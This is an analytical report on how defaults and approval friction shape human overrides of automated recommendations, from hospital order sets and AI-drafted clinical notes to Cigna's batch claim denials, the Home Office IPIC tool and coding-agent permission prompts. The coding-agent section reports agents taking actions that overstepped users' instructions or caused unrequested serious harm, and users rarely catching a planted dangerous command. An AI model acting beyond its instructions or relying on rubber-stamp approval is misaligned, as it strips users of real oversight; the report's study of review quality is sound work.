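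When every box was already ticked, clinicians ordered about three more tests per patient than with either of the other forms. Fierce Healthcare's *Software design can affect lab tests ordered* reports an extra cost of about $71 per patient. Trust in experts is unlikely to explain the difference, because that form doesn't indicate which tests matter. The clinicians may have found unticking boxes tedious, or felt that cancelling a test was riskier than never ordering it.

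However, doctors ordered a larger number of clinically relevant tests with either pre-ticked form than with the blank one. Some may have accepted tests from the experts' list that they didn't want, but others may have been reminded of tests they would have forgotten. The blank form is therefore an imperfect measure of what doctors prefer.

The same problem arises with platelet counts, blood tests that one hospital wanted doctors to order after transfusions. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review, reports that doctors ordered the test for 7% of patients before the hospital made it a default, 59.4% while it was the default, and 7.5% once the hospital reversed the change. The return to the starting point is strong evidence that the default caused the rise, but it doesn't show that doctors objected to the test, since they may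 just have gone back to forgetting it.

### Low override rates and agreement

The last column estimates what fraction of acceptances in these studies reflected agreement. It divides the share of people who chose the option when it wasn't the default by the share who chose it when it was.

| Option | Chosen when not the default | Chosen when the default | Override rate | Acceptances that were agreement |
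|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 opioid tablets, Philadelphia | 20.6% | 43.3% | 56.7% | 48% |
| 20 opioid tablets, Wisconsin | 22.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 46% |
| Generic drug | 75% | 98% | 2% | 77% |
| 90-day statin supply | 70.7% | 91.7% | 8.3% | 77% |
| Platelet count after transfusion | 7% | 59.4% | 40.6% | 12% |

Doctors were least likely to override the two defaults they agreed with most. They overrode the platelet test in about four cases in ten, but hardly any of those who accepted it would have ordered it unprompted. A default can therefore have a large effect even when doctors often override it.

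The percentages are rough because calculating them meant assuming that nothing else changed between the two periods, which the New York trial gives reason to doubt, and that nobody rejected an option merely because it was the default. For the platelet figures, it also meant assuming that every doctor saw the ticked box. Five defaults are too few to establish a general rule, especially because hospitals tend to choose defaults that most doctors already favour.

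*Addressing 'hard-to-fund' research questions in bowel research* (2026) proposes comparing two treatments by randomising which one is pre-selected for the doctor. It measures the strength of a default by how rarely people override it. This works only if researchers check the override rates for both defaults. Suppose 5% of doctors override drug A when it is the default, while 90% override drug B in favour of A. Then 95% of patients receive A when A is the default, and 90% receive it when B is. Switching the default changes treatment for only 5 patients in 100, even though doctors rarely override drug A.

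### AI drafts of patient messages

Some hospitals now use language models to draft replies to the messages patients send through their online accounts. The draft appears alongside the patient's message, and the doctor can send it, edit it or write her own. Changing a few words takes little effort, but checking whether the draft is right may mean reading the patient's record.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. The researchers planted errors in four of the drafts to see whether the doctors would catch them. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts. Each one was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor addressed all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

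These acceptances don't amount to agreement, because a doctor who noticed a dangerous mistake would presumably have removed it. The effort of editing can't explain much either, since deleting a wrong sentence would have taken seconds. More likely, the doctors left mistakes in because checking takes effort and they believed the drafts were usually right, as 14 of the 18 were. But no group of doctors wrote replies from scratch, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes and omissions they would have made without the drafts.

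In ordinary use, doctors seem to send few AI drafts unchanged. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that few clinicians in live pilots used the drafts, and that nearly all the drafts needed editing before they were sent. But an edited draft has not necessarily been checked for errors. One of Biro's doctors could have added a friendly opening to all 18 replies without correcting any errors, and a log would have shown 18 edited drafts.

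The edits can be substantial. In one example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, the doctor replaced a 103-word draft about knee and elbow pain with a 59-word reply. In another, the doctor kept the first paragraph unchanged and added details about the patient to the second.

Overriding a default usually takes more effort than accepting it, but drafted text can reverse this. A Dartmouth study of more than 146,000 patient conversations, described in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), found that drafts often missed clinical context. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns that correcting a draft may take longer than writing the reply from scratch. A doctor in a hurry might then reject an acceptable draft because starting over is easier, so a high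 override rate wouldn't necessarily mean that doctors disagreed with the drafts.

AI-drafted replies may still be useful. The scoping review reports that many clinicians felt less burdened, though measured time savings were inconsistent. Patients may also get better-written answers. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment in which 49 health professionals evaluated replies to 20 patient messages, with half the replies written by a language model and half by doctors. The model's replies scored higher for empathy and readability, with no significant difference in accuracy.

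### AI drafts of visit notes

Other software listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. The doctor reads the note, makes any changes and signs it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) reports that doctors signed 14.9% of these notes without changing a word. In the median note, they changed 9% of the words. These figures cover only 960 of the 7,545 AI-written notes, because the vendor's measure of editing was missing for the rest.

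The average share of words that each doctor changed in the software's drafts ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Specialty explains some of this variation. The median was about 8% in family practice but 34% among ear, nose and throat doctors, whose notes the software may have written less well. Even so, an overall average is a poor guide to how carefully any one doctor reviews her notes.

Counting changed words also mixes additions to a draft with rejections of its content. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (2026), which covered 248 notes, clinicians added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. Across all the notes, they removed about 5% of the AI's words. They mostly completed the drafts and rarely rejected anything in them. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* (2026) points out that similarity scores, which compare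 the draft with the final note, can't show which content changed. Correcting one drug dose barely affects the score, but it may matter more than rewriting three paragraphs.

The emergency department study also estimated how much time the software could save. Typing a final note by hand at 52 words a minute would take about 4.2 minutes. Reading a draft would take about 45 seconds and typing the added words about 1.4 minutes, so the doctor would save roughly half the time. But this estimate doesn't include time to compare the draft with what the patient said. In simulations covered by *For the record*, a 2026 review of this software, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. The notes in the two sources may differ in length and difficulty, but careful checking could use up much of the time that drafting saves.

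Checking can be worth the time. The same review reports that having a person check notes produced by speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is a far better result than in Biro's experiment, perhaps because a garbled word is easier to notice than a fluent but false sentence. Omissions are particularly hard to catch because the doctor has to remember what is missing.

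Doctors also seem to check more when they expect someone to question the note. In interviews for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), those who faced more scrutiny over billing and legal liability, and whose cases needed more complex reasoning, reported putting more effort into corrections. Some used the software only for the sections they considered reliable. They may sign those sections almost unchanged because they have already decided to trust the software there.

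## One-click and batch approval

A doctor who signs a drafted note has at least opened it, but other software lets people approve a recommendation without opening it, approve hundreds at once, or turn off approval prompts.

### How approval gets cheaper

A confirm button reduces approval to one click, and a keyboard shortcut saves reaching for the mouse, but the reviewer still sees the cases one at a time. An "accept all" button or a signature at the bottom of a list approves many cases at once, so she can approve some she has never looked at. With standing permission, she approves a whole type of case in advance, and the software no longer prompts her for each one.

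Coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer, offer several of these shortcuts. According to OpenAI, users of its coding agent, Codex, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Anthropic's *How we approach security* describes similar options in the company's own agent, Claude Code. Users can accept file edits in batches, and a user or an organisation can list commands that need no approval.

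Suppose a reviewer at an insurance company has 200 claims to clear, and the software recommends refusing all of them. Reading one claim takes her 45 seconds, about the same as the estimate for reading an AI-drafted emergency note. All the times in the table are illustrative.

| How she clears the queue | Total time | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reads each claim, then signs | 2.5 hours | 45 seconds |
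| Clicks a button for each claim without reading it | 10 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Presses a key for each claim without reading it | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 1 second |
| Signs four lists of 50 claims | 40 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Gives standing permission | 10 seconds | 0.05 seconds, and less with every new claim |

When a reviewer signs a list of claims all at once, taking one off the list and explaining why may take exactly as long as it did when she reviewed them one at a time. Batch signing still prevents overrides because she has to notice a claim before she can reject it, so making rejection easier won't recover those overrides.

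A reviewer's average time per claim limits the share of claims she could have read in full, though it doesn't show how she divided her attention among them. That share can't exceed the average time per claim divided by the time it takes to read one. If she averages 3 seconds per claim and each takes 45 seconds to read, she reads at most one in 15 in full.

Standing permission also changes the denominator of the override rate. Suppose a coding agent would ask a user 100 questions, and she would say no to three. If she gives standing permission for 80 routine actions, and the three she objects to are among the other 20, her override rate rises from 3% to 15%.

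### Cigna's batches of denials

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, about one of the largest American health insurers. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system checks the test or treatment on a claim against a list of conditions for which Cigna accepts it. Cigna says the system can pay matching claims automatically. Claims that don't match go to a company doctor for denial.

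Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the company's doctors signed claim denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Company documents recorded more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That totals about 100 hours, enough time to read at most 8,000 claims if each takes 45 seconds.

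Cigna disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds per claim, but the number of denials also limits how long each review could have taken. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have averaged only 9.5 seconds per claim. These figures don't give an override rate because they leave out any claims that doctors removed from a batch and paid.

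The low cost of approving denials in batches also affected which claims Cigna denied. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reviewing the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had simply paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, which it went on to do. Officials estimated that Cigna would deny 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, so a full review would probably have cost more than it saved.

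Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, that it was incorrect to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them, and that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing setting out both sides' positions, its lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. They said that doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and said it used the process for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments.

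The two sides disagree partly about what a doctor needed to read. Someone who knows the coverage policy might compare a procedure with a diagnosis in a few seconds, though 1.2 seconds would be very quick even for that. Deciding whether a particular patient needed the test would require reading the patient's file. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx claims. He also defended the system as a way to avoid paying for unneeded or even harmful care. Both could be true, in which case the signatures were a formality but many of the denials were correct.

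Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their main claim, for benefits under their health plans, and removed three of the six named plaintiffs. He allowed the other three to argue that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members, and two of them to argue that it had also violated California's unfair competition law. One of the remaining three withdrew in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

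By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their case for representing other patients by 29 October 2026 and that Cigna respond in January 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. The California case had therefore not reached the question of how carefully the doctors reviewed the claims. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

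### Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent may need to delete a file, install a program or send data over the internet. In its more cautious settings, it shows the user the command and waits for approval. Rejecting the command is usually about as easy as approving it.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic suspects that many users click without reading, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. These rejections show that users are willing to say no, but a plan contains more to disagree with than a command that lists files, and a user may reject a plan simply to ask for a change.

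Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. By June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing every shell command. Another 43% had rules covering whole programming languages, such as one allowing any command that starts with "python". Anthropic considers these rules essentially equivalent to allowing every shell command.

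OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Codex users who tire of approval prompts and switch to a mode with no enforced limits. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed all commands beginning with "python". One configuration file permanently allowed a command that launches Codex in its unrestricted mode.

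Experienced users of AI agents give more permission in advance. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had reached 750. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic infers that experienced users have shifted to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

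That seems plausible, although people who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, so switching away from step-by-step approval would by itself lead to some increase in interruptions. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only some of these involve catching a dangerous action. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, since those who distrusted it had less reason to keep using it.

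All these figures describe users who had to choose to turn the prompts off. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate AI model checks each action and blocks risky ones. Future figures for automatic approval will therefore include people who never chose it.

### Speed and carelessness

Fast approval may simply mean that the cases are easy. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The agent could carry out 9,280 of them without approval because they fell within set limits. The other 720 would have interrupted the user, but a second AI model reviewed them instead and approved 713, or 99%, a rate that boredom can't explain. Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, so they reject a larger share than OpenAI's automatic reviewer does, though the two products require approval for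 different things.

When nearly all prompts are safe, the approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully users review them. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 prompts are for dangerous commands. A user who rejects exactly those 10 approves 99.0% of the prompts. A user who catches only one of them approves 99.9%, less than a percentage point more, but lets nine dangerous commands through.

Easy cases are a less convincing explanation for why people stop supervising altogether. Among agents that Anthropic's customers built, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. If people relaxed only when the work was easy, they should be involved more often in complex tasks. However, approving each step of a long task is impractical, and complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

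Earlier screening can also make a quick review reasonable, but its effect on the approval rate depends on what it removes. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that Claude Code automatically allows some harmless commands, such as one that displays a file. Without prompts for those commands, users should reject a larger share of the prompts they do see. If the software instead blocks dangerous commands first, users have little left to reject.

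Cigna says that its doctors could work efficiently by relying on evidence-based coverage policies, but this holds only if the policy suits the patient. ProPublica describes Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to pay for even though the test had confirmed that he was deficient. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor gave a reason specific to van Terheyden's records and still made the mistake, so a closer look at a case doesn't guarantee a better decision.

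People may also approve quickly because the software has been reliable. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It was sensible for staff to intervene less as the agent improved. But their trust is based on hundreds of routine commands, and a harmful command may be unlike any of them.

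Anthropic tested whether people would reject a dangerous command while answering permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, the testers were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and those who had answered 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start.

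Anthropic used the experiment to argue for auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The version described in its earlier post missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and Anthropic conceded there that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every command. The comparison therefore favours automatic checks over the way people typically click through approvals, but not necessarily over careful review.

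Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests that the approval prompts did not give users much protection. But users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and the pattern could be different in unflagged sessions.

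For insurance claims, the obvious evidence is how often denials are later reversed. ProPublica reported that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, in a letter to Cigna, cited a reversal rate of about 80% for denials of treatment requests, with the caveat "if these figures are at all illustrative" of Cigna's commercial plans. But few patients appeal. Cigna expected appeals against 5% of PxDx denials, while InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* quotes the plaintiffs' estimate that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

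If patients appeal 5% of denials and win 80% of those appeals, Cigna reverses 4% of all its denials. Nobody re-examines the other 95%, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true share well below 80%. Patients can also submit new information on appeal, so a reversal doesn't prove that the first doctor misread what was on the screen.

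A random sample of approved recommendations avoids the first of these problems. Independent reviewers would examine each case without knowing what the software recommended or how long the original reviewer took. Their results should differ depending on why the original reviewers approved quickly.

| Why approval was fast | Errors among approved recommendations | If the software gets worse |
|---|---|---|
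| Easy cases | Few, even among the fastest approvals | Rejections rise promptly |
| Earlier screening | Few, except where the screening has a blind spot | Rejections rise only if reviewers can see what the screening misses |
| Well-earned trust | Few while the software stays reliable | Rejections rise once reviewers notice mistakes |
| Carelessness | About as many as the software makes | Rejections barely change |

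Reviewers who approve carelessly will still let few errors through if the software is excellent, so a sample used to judge them should also include the recommendations they rejected. Suppose the software makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations. Reviewers who catch 40 of them are doing useful work, even at three seconds a case. If they catch only two, they are adding very little, though the software may still be good.

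Independent doctors could check Cigna's 300,000 denials by re-examining 400 of them, chosen at random, with the patients' files open. At ten minutes each, they would need about 67 hours, and they could estimate the share of wrong denials to within about five percentage points.

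## Extra work attached to rejecting a recommendation

Batch signing and standing permission reduce the work of approving a recommendation. An organisation can create a similar imbalance by adding work to rejection instead. It may ask reviewers to explain their rejections but not their acceptances, or refuse to record a rejection until the reviewer has entered the right answer.

Supplying the right answer is usually harder than giving a reason for rejecting a recommendation, because people can often tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. A doctor who has to explain why she is rejecting a recommended dose of 250 mg can write that the patient's kidneys have recovered since the blood test. If she also has to enter a better dose, she may need to phone a pharmacist.

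Organisations have sensible reasons to ask more of people who reject a recommendation. Developers can use their explanations to find where the software goes wrong, and managers can use them to notice a reviewer who rejects out of habit or prejudice. When a reviewer accepts, the organisation can already look up why the software made the recommendation. An organisation could ask for reasons for both answers, but that would add work to every case.

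The extra work mostly discourages overrides the reviewer is unsure about. Suppose a reviewer considers it equally bad to accept a wrong recommendation and to reject a right one, and would give up ten minutes to avoid either mistake. If rejecting takes no extra time, she rejects whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right, but if it takes four minutes of writing, she rejects only when she is at least 70% sure. At 70%, rejecting avoids a mistake seven times in ten and causes one three times in ten, so it is worth four minutes to her on average, which is the time the writing takes.

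The requirement therefore stops the overrides she was between 50% and 70% sure about. If her confidence is well founded, most of those would have been right, so her decisions get worse. If she is overconfident, most of them may have been mistakes, and her decisions improve. Overconfidence is plausible, given the study in which nine in ten judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it.

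### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, has a one-sided explanation rule in a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* described the rule in October 2024, after the campaign group had spent a year making freedom-of-information requests. The Home Office gave its own account of the tool to the Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator for data protection and freedom of information, which published it in ICO's *Decision notice* (2024). A recommendation goes through these steps:

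1. A "business rule", which sets conditions that a case must or must not meet, searches the widest possible pool of records and recommends a next immigration action to consider.
2. Managers can narrow the results to suit their current priorities.
3. IPIC lists the remaining recommendations in order of priority.
4. An official accepts the recommendation if the action is appropriate, or rejects it if not.
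5. If the official accepts, staff still have to enter the action in the main casework system before it can happen.

Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. Privacy International asks what would stop staff with tough targets and a backlog from rubber-stamping recommendations, since that is so much less work than examining them critically.

Under several of the rules, officials can also change a rejection for longer than they can change an acceptance. Suppose an official accepts 80 recommendations and rejects 20, then changes his mind about four of each. If he can still change all eight, he ends up with 20 rejections. If he can change only the rejections, he ends up with 16, even though his opinions are the same. The Home Office may have a practical reason for the difference. Once staff have entered an accepted action in the casework system,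 changing the answer in IPIC could leave two contradictory records.

If a tool like this also let officials put recommendations on hold, its override rate would be harder to interpret. Suppose they accepted 60 recommendations, rejected 15 and held 25. They would have overridden 15% of all recommendations but 20% of those they had decided. If holding a case took less effort than rejecting it, officials might have held some of the 25 to avoid writing up a rejection.

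### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office told the ICO that it encourages staff to reject a recommendation when they think the action is inappropriate, and that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations. It also stressed that accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action.

Encouraging staff to reject recommendations should make them less likely to treat one as an order, because they know the Home Office expects some rejections. But it doesn't shorten the explanation required for each rejection. The lack of acceptance targets is also reassuring, but Privacy International was worried about workload. An official with 60 cases to clear by Friday saves time by accepting recommendations, even if nobody counts how many he accepts.

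The Home Office's point about the casework system has merit because friction depends on the total work that follows each answer, and accepting a recommendation creates work too. If explaining a rejection takes one minute and entering an accepted action takes five, an official who does both jobs saves four minutes by rejecting. But if a colleague enters the accepted actions, accepting is still quicker for the official. He may also check less carefully because he expects the colleague to catch any mistake, while the colleague assumes that he has already checked.

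The regulator accepted the Home Office's explanation of how IPIC works, but the case was about whether the Home Office could keep parts of its documents secret, and the regulator ruled that it could. The regulator read the withheld passages but did not have to find out how carefully officials reviewed recommendations. The Home Office said it checks its data and business rules every year using random samples. These checks could reveal a faulty rule, but they would show whether officials had been catching the faults only if they also covered officials' responses to recommendations.

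The Home Office says that IPIC only recommends which case a caseworker should prioritise, not whether to grant an application or what bail conditions to set. Privacy International disputes this, saying that training materials refer to recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens living in Britain before Brexit could apply to stay.

The person whose request led to the ruling also argued that the training guide indicated a wider use, and the regulator disagreed. But the Home Office's own description goes a little beyond sorting. It defines accepting a recommendation as judging that "the immigration action is appropriate", which is more than choosing which file to open first but less than deciding the case.

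A low override rate would be less worrying if IPIC only sorts cases, since a caseworker who wrongly accepts a recommendation might spend ten minutes on a file that could have waited. It would matter far more if officials were approving steps towards deportation. Bad records could cause either kind of mistake. Privacy International points to thousands of cases in which people were listed with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status, and an official who accepts a recommendation without opening the file is unlikely to notice such errors.

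Computer Weekly reports that the campaign group filed a 94-page complaint with the regulator on 18 August 2025. The group argues that IPIC and a second tool, used to review electronic tagging, break privacy law.

### An experiment on supplying the right answer

A randomised experiment gives more direct evidence of how extra work affects overrides, though on a task with much lower stakes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 paid participants in the United States, recruited through the website Prolific, to check greenhouse gas emissions figures.

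Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, one at a time. A figure attributed to an AI, such as a company's emissions from purchased electricity in 2020, appeared above each table, and the participant had to mark it correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so that they could control which were wrong. They based the errors on mistakes language models had made in an earlier project, and experts had already established the right answers.

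The experiment varied three things independently, which produced eight groups.

| What varied | One version | Other version | Effect on later answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work needed to reject | Mark the figure incorrect | Mark it incorrect and enter the correct value | Fewer corrections |
| First three suggestions | All correct | All wrong | No clear effect |
| Pay | £1.95 | £1.95, plus 75p for the most accurate 10% | No clear effect |

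Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven suggestions, four wrong and three right, because the first three were part of the experiment. The undercorrection rate is the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, and the overcorrection rate is the share of right suggestions that they rejected. Accuracy is the share of all seven that people handled correctly.

Participants made fewer corrections when they had to enter a correct value. Undercorrection rose, as one would expect if people let errors through to save work, but overcorrection fell. In a direct comparison of the groups, accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 3% of such experiments). In a regression that adjusted for participants' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent, the requirement was still associated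 with fewer corrections and less overcorrection, but not with a difference in accuracy.

### Why the abstract sounds worse than the results

According to the paper's abstract, requiring corrections "reduced human engagement" and made people more likely to accept incorrect suggestions. Overcorrection also fell and accuracy held up, but the abstract omits both results. Someone who read only the abstract would conclude that the requirement made checking worse.

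"Engagement" here seems to mean the number of corrections. By that measure, someone who studied a table and rightly left a figure unchanged counts as less engaged than someone who wrongly changed it. The main text is more cautious and describes only a weak tendency for people to report fewer errors to save work.

The accuracy figures also show how often participants would have been right in the cases where the extra work discouraged them from making a correction. A participant lost a right answer for each rightful correction she gave up and gained one for each mistaken correction she gave up. If accuracy didn't change, about half of the discouraged corrections must have been mistaken, and if it rose by two points, more than half were.

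Suppose, for illustration, that undercorrection rose by 3 percentage points. Participants would then have missed, on average, 0.12 more of the four planted errors. For accuracy across all seven suggestions to rise by two percentage points, they would have had to handle 0.14 more suggestions correctly overall, and so make 0.26 fewer mistaken corrections. With three right suggestions, overcorrection would have fallen by nearly 9 percentage points.

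On these figures, the requirement does more harm than good if missing an error is more than about twice as bad as changing a correct value. That could easily be true when the missed error is a dangerous drug dose or a mistaken deportation.

The case for requiring extra work to reject a suggestion also depends on how often the software is wrong, and it looks much stronger when errors are rare. Beck and colleagues made four of the seven scored suggestions wrong, far more than most organisations would tolerate. If only 5 suggestions in 100 were wrong and the same changes applied, the requirement would prevent about eight mistaken corrections in every 100 suggestions and add one missed error in every 670.

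One table makes the fall in overcorrection harder to interpret. It came from a report by the technology company BlackBerry, and only 21% of participants handled it correctly, although the AI's figure was right. To recognize that the figure was right, they had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Someone who wrongly suspected the figure but couldn't find a better one might have accepted it to get past the box, and would have been marked correct without understanding the table any better. The researchers acknowledge that crowdworkers were unlikely to have this knowledge and that another report might have been more informative.

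Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Changing the rejection form would not help people who don't recognise the error.

### Who corrected more

In *Bias in the Loop*, three bad suggestions at the start did not make the people checking emissions more suspicious of the rest. Participants in Forsgren and colleagues' experiment did adjust their trust to a default's record, but they had full feedback, while those checking emissions had to work out for themselves whether the AI had been wrong.

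The bonus had no clear effect either. Participants may already have been doing their best, or they may have thought that 75p was too little or that they couldn't reach the top 10%.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else Beck and colleagues measured. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey on their attitudes. Those who liked AI more accepted more of the wrong suggestions, while sceptics made more corrections and were more accurate. In the abstract, Beck and colleagues present this as evidence that enthusiasts rely on AI to a dangerous degree.

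The high error rate gave sceptics an advantage, though. Someone who rejected all seven scored suggestions without reading them would have been right 57% of the time, compared with 43% for accepting them all. Sceptics also overcorrected more often, which could easily have made them the less accurate group if the software had been right 95% of the time.

Once people have spent long enough to read a case, extra time is a poor guide to how carefully they check it or how good their decision is. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether they got it right or wrong, and hardly longer on right suggestions than on wrong ones. The regression did link more time on the whole task with higher accuracy, but also with more overcorrection.

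Beck and colleagues suggest that, if the extra work discourages people from reporting errors, one group could judge whether each suggestion is right and another could supply the correct values. This split would suit tasks like theirs, but it is harder to apply to a rule like IPIC's, because the official who rejects a recommendation is the one who knows why.

The experiment probably understates the burden in ordinary jobs. Participants checked only ten tables, and typing numbers becomes more tedious after hundreds of entries. On the other hand, they were not experts and were not responsible for what happened to the figures. A caseworker who knows a mistake could lead to someone's detention has a much stronger reason to spend a few minutes on an explanation. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave similarly if rejecting an AI's credit recommendation required extra paperwork.

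### Kentucky's judges

Bail decisions in Kentucky appear to contradict the idea that overrides stay rare when only they require an explanation. A 2011 law required judges to consider a score estimating the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit another crime before trial. For defendants with low or moderate scores, the default became release without money bail. Judges who departed from this default had to give a reason.

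Judges often overrode the default set by the law, even though they had to explain why. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that the law changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly, and that the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

This doesn't show that the explanation rule had no effect. Judges might have departed from the default even more often without it, and because the rule and the new default took effect together, comparing bail decisions before and after the law can't separate their effects. The rule was also a small obstacle, since writing a sentence let a judge avoid a much larger risk. Kentucky elects its judges, and one who releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime may face criticism in the newspapers and lose votes at the next election.

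IPIC may put the opposite pressure on its users. If an official rejects a recommended enforcement action and the person later commits a crime, the written explanation identifies the official who rejected it. An official who wrongly accepts a recommendation can cite it in their defense. Requiring a written explanation could therefore discourage more overrides at the Home Office than in a Kentucky courtroom, even if the explanations took equally long to write.

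Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Requiring a reason did not prevent this disparity, but the records allowed a researcher to detect it.

In a later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that recommending leniency made judges more lenient in borderline cases. This is probably because a recommendation gave them some protection from blame if a released defendant committed another crime. Judges could thus override the default often and still be influenced by it when they were least sure.

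## Missing options, hidden controls and supervisor sign-off

Kentucky judges can set whatever bail they think right if they give a reason, but many reviewers of software recommendations have less freedom. The outcome they want may be missing from the menu, or the control for it may be on a page they never open. Some need a supervisor's permission to change a recommendation, and others can change it in only one direction.

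Suppose a doctor reviews 100 recommended doses and disagrees with 20. She would lower the dose for 10 patients, raise it for 6 and withhold the drug from 4. If she could make all these changes easily, her override rate would be 20%. The table shows what might happen if she couldn't.

| Barrier | On the dose screen | What she does about the 20 disagreements | Recorded override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
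| Missing option | She can change the dose but not withhold the drug | Changes 16 doses and accepts 4 | 16% |
| Hidden control | The box for changing a dose is on a second page | Accepts 12 before she finds the box, then changes 8 | 8% |
| Superior's consent | A senior doctor must approve each change | Asks to change 10 and gets approval for 7 | 7% |
| One-way changes | She can lower a dose or withhold the drug, but not raise a dose | Lowers 10, withholds 4 and accepts 6 | 14% |

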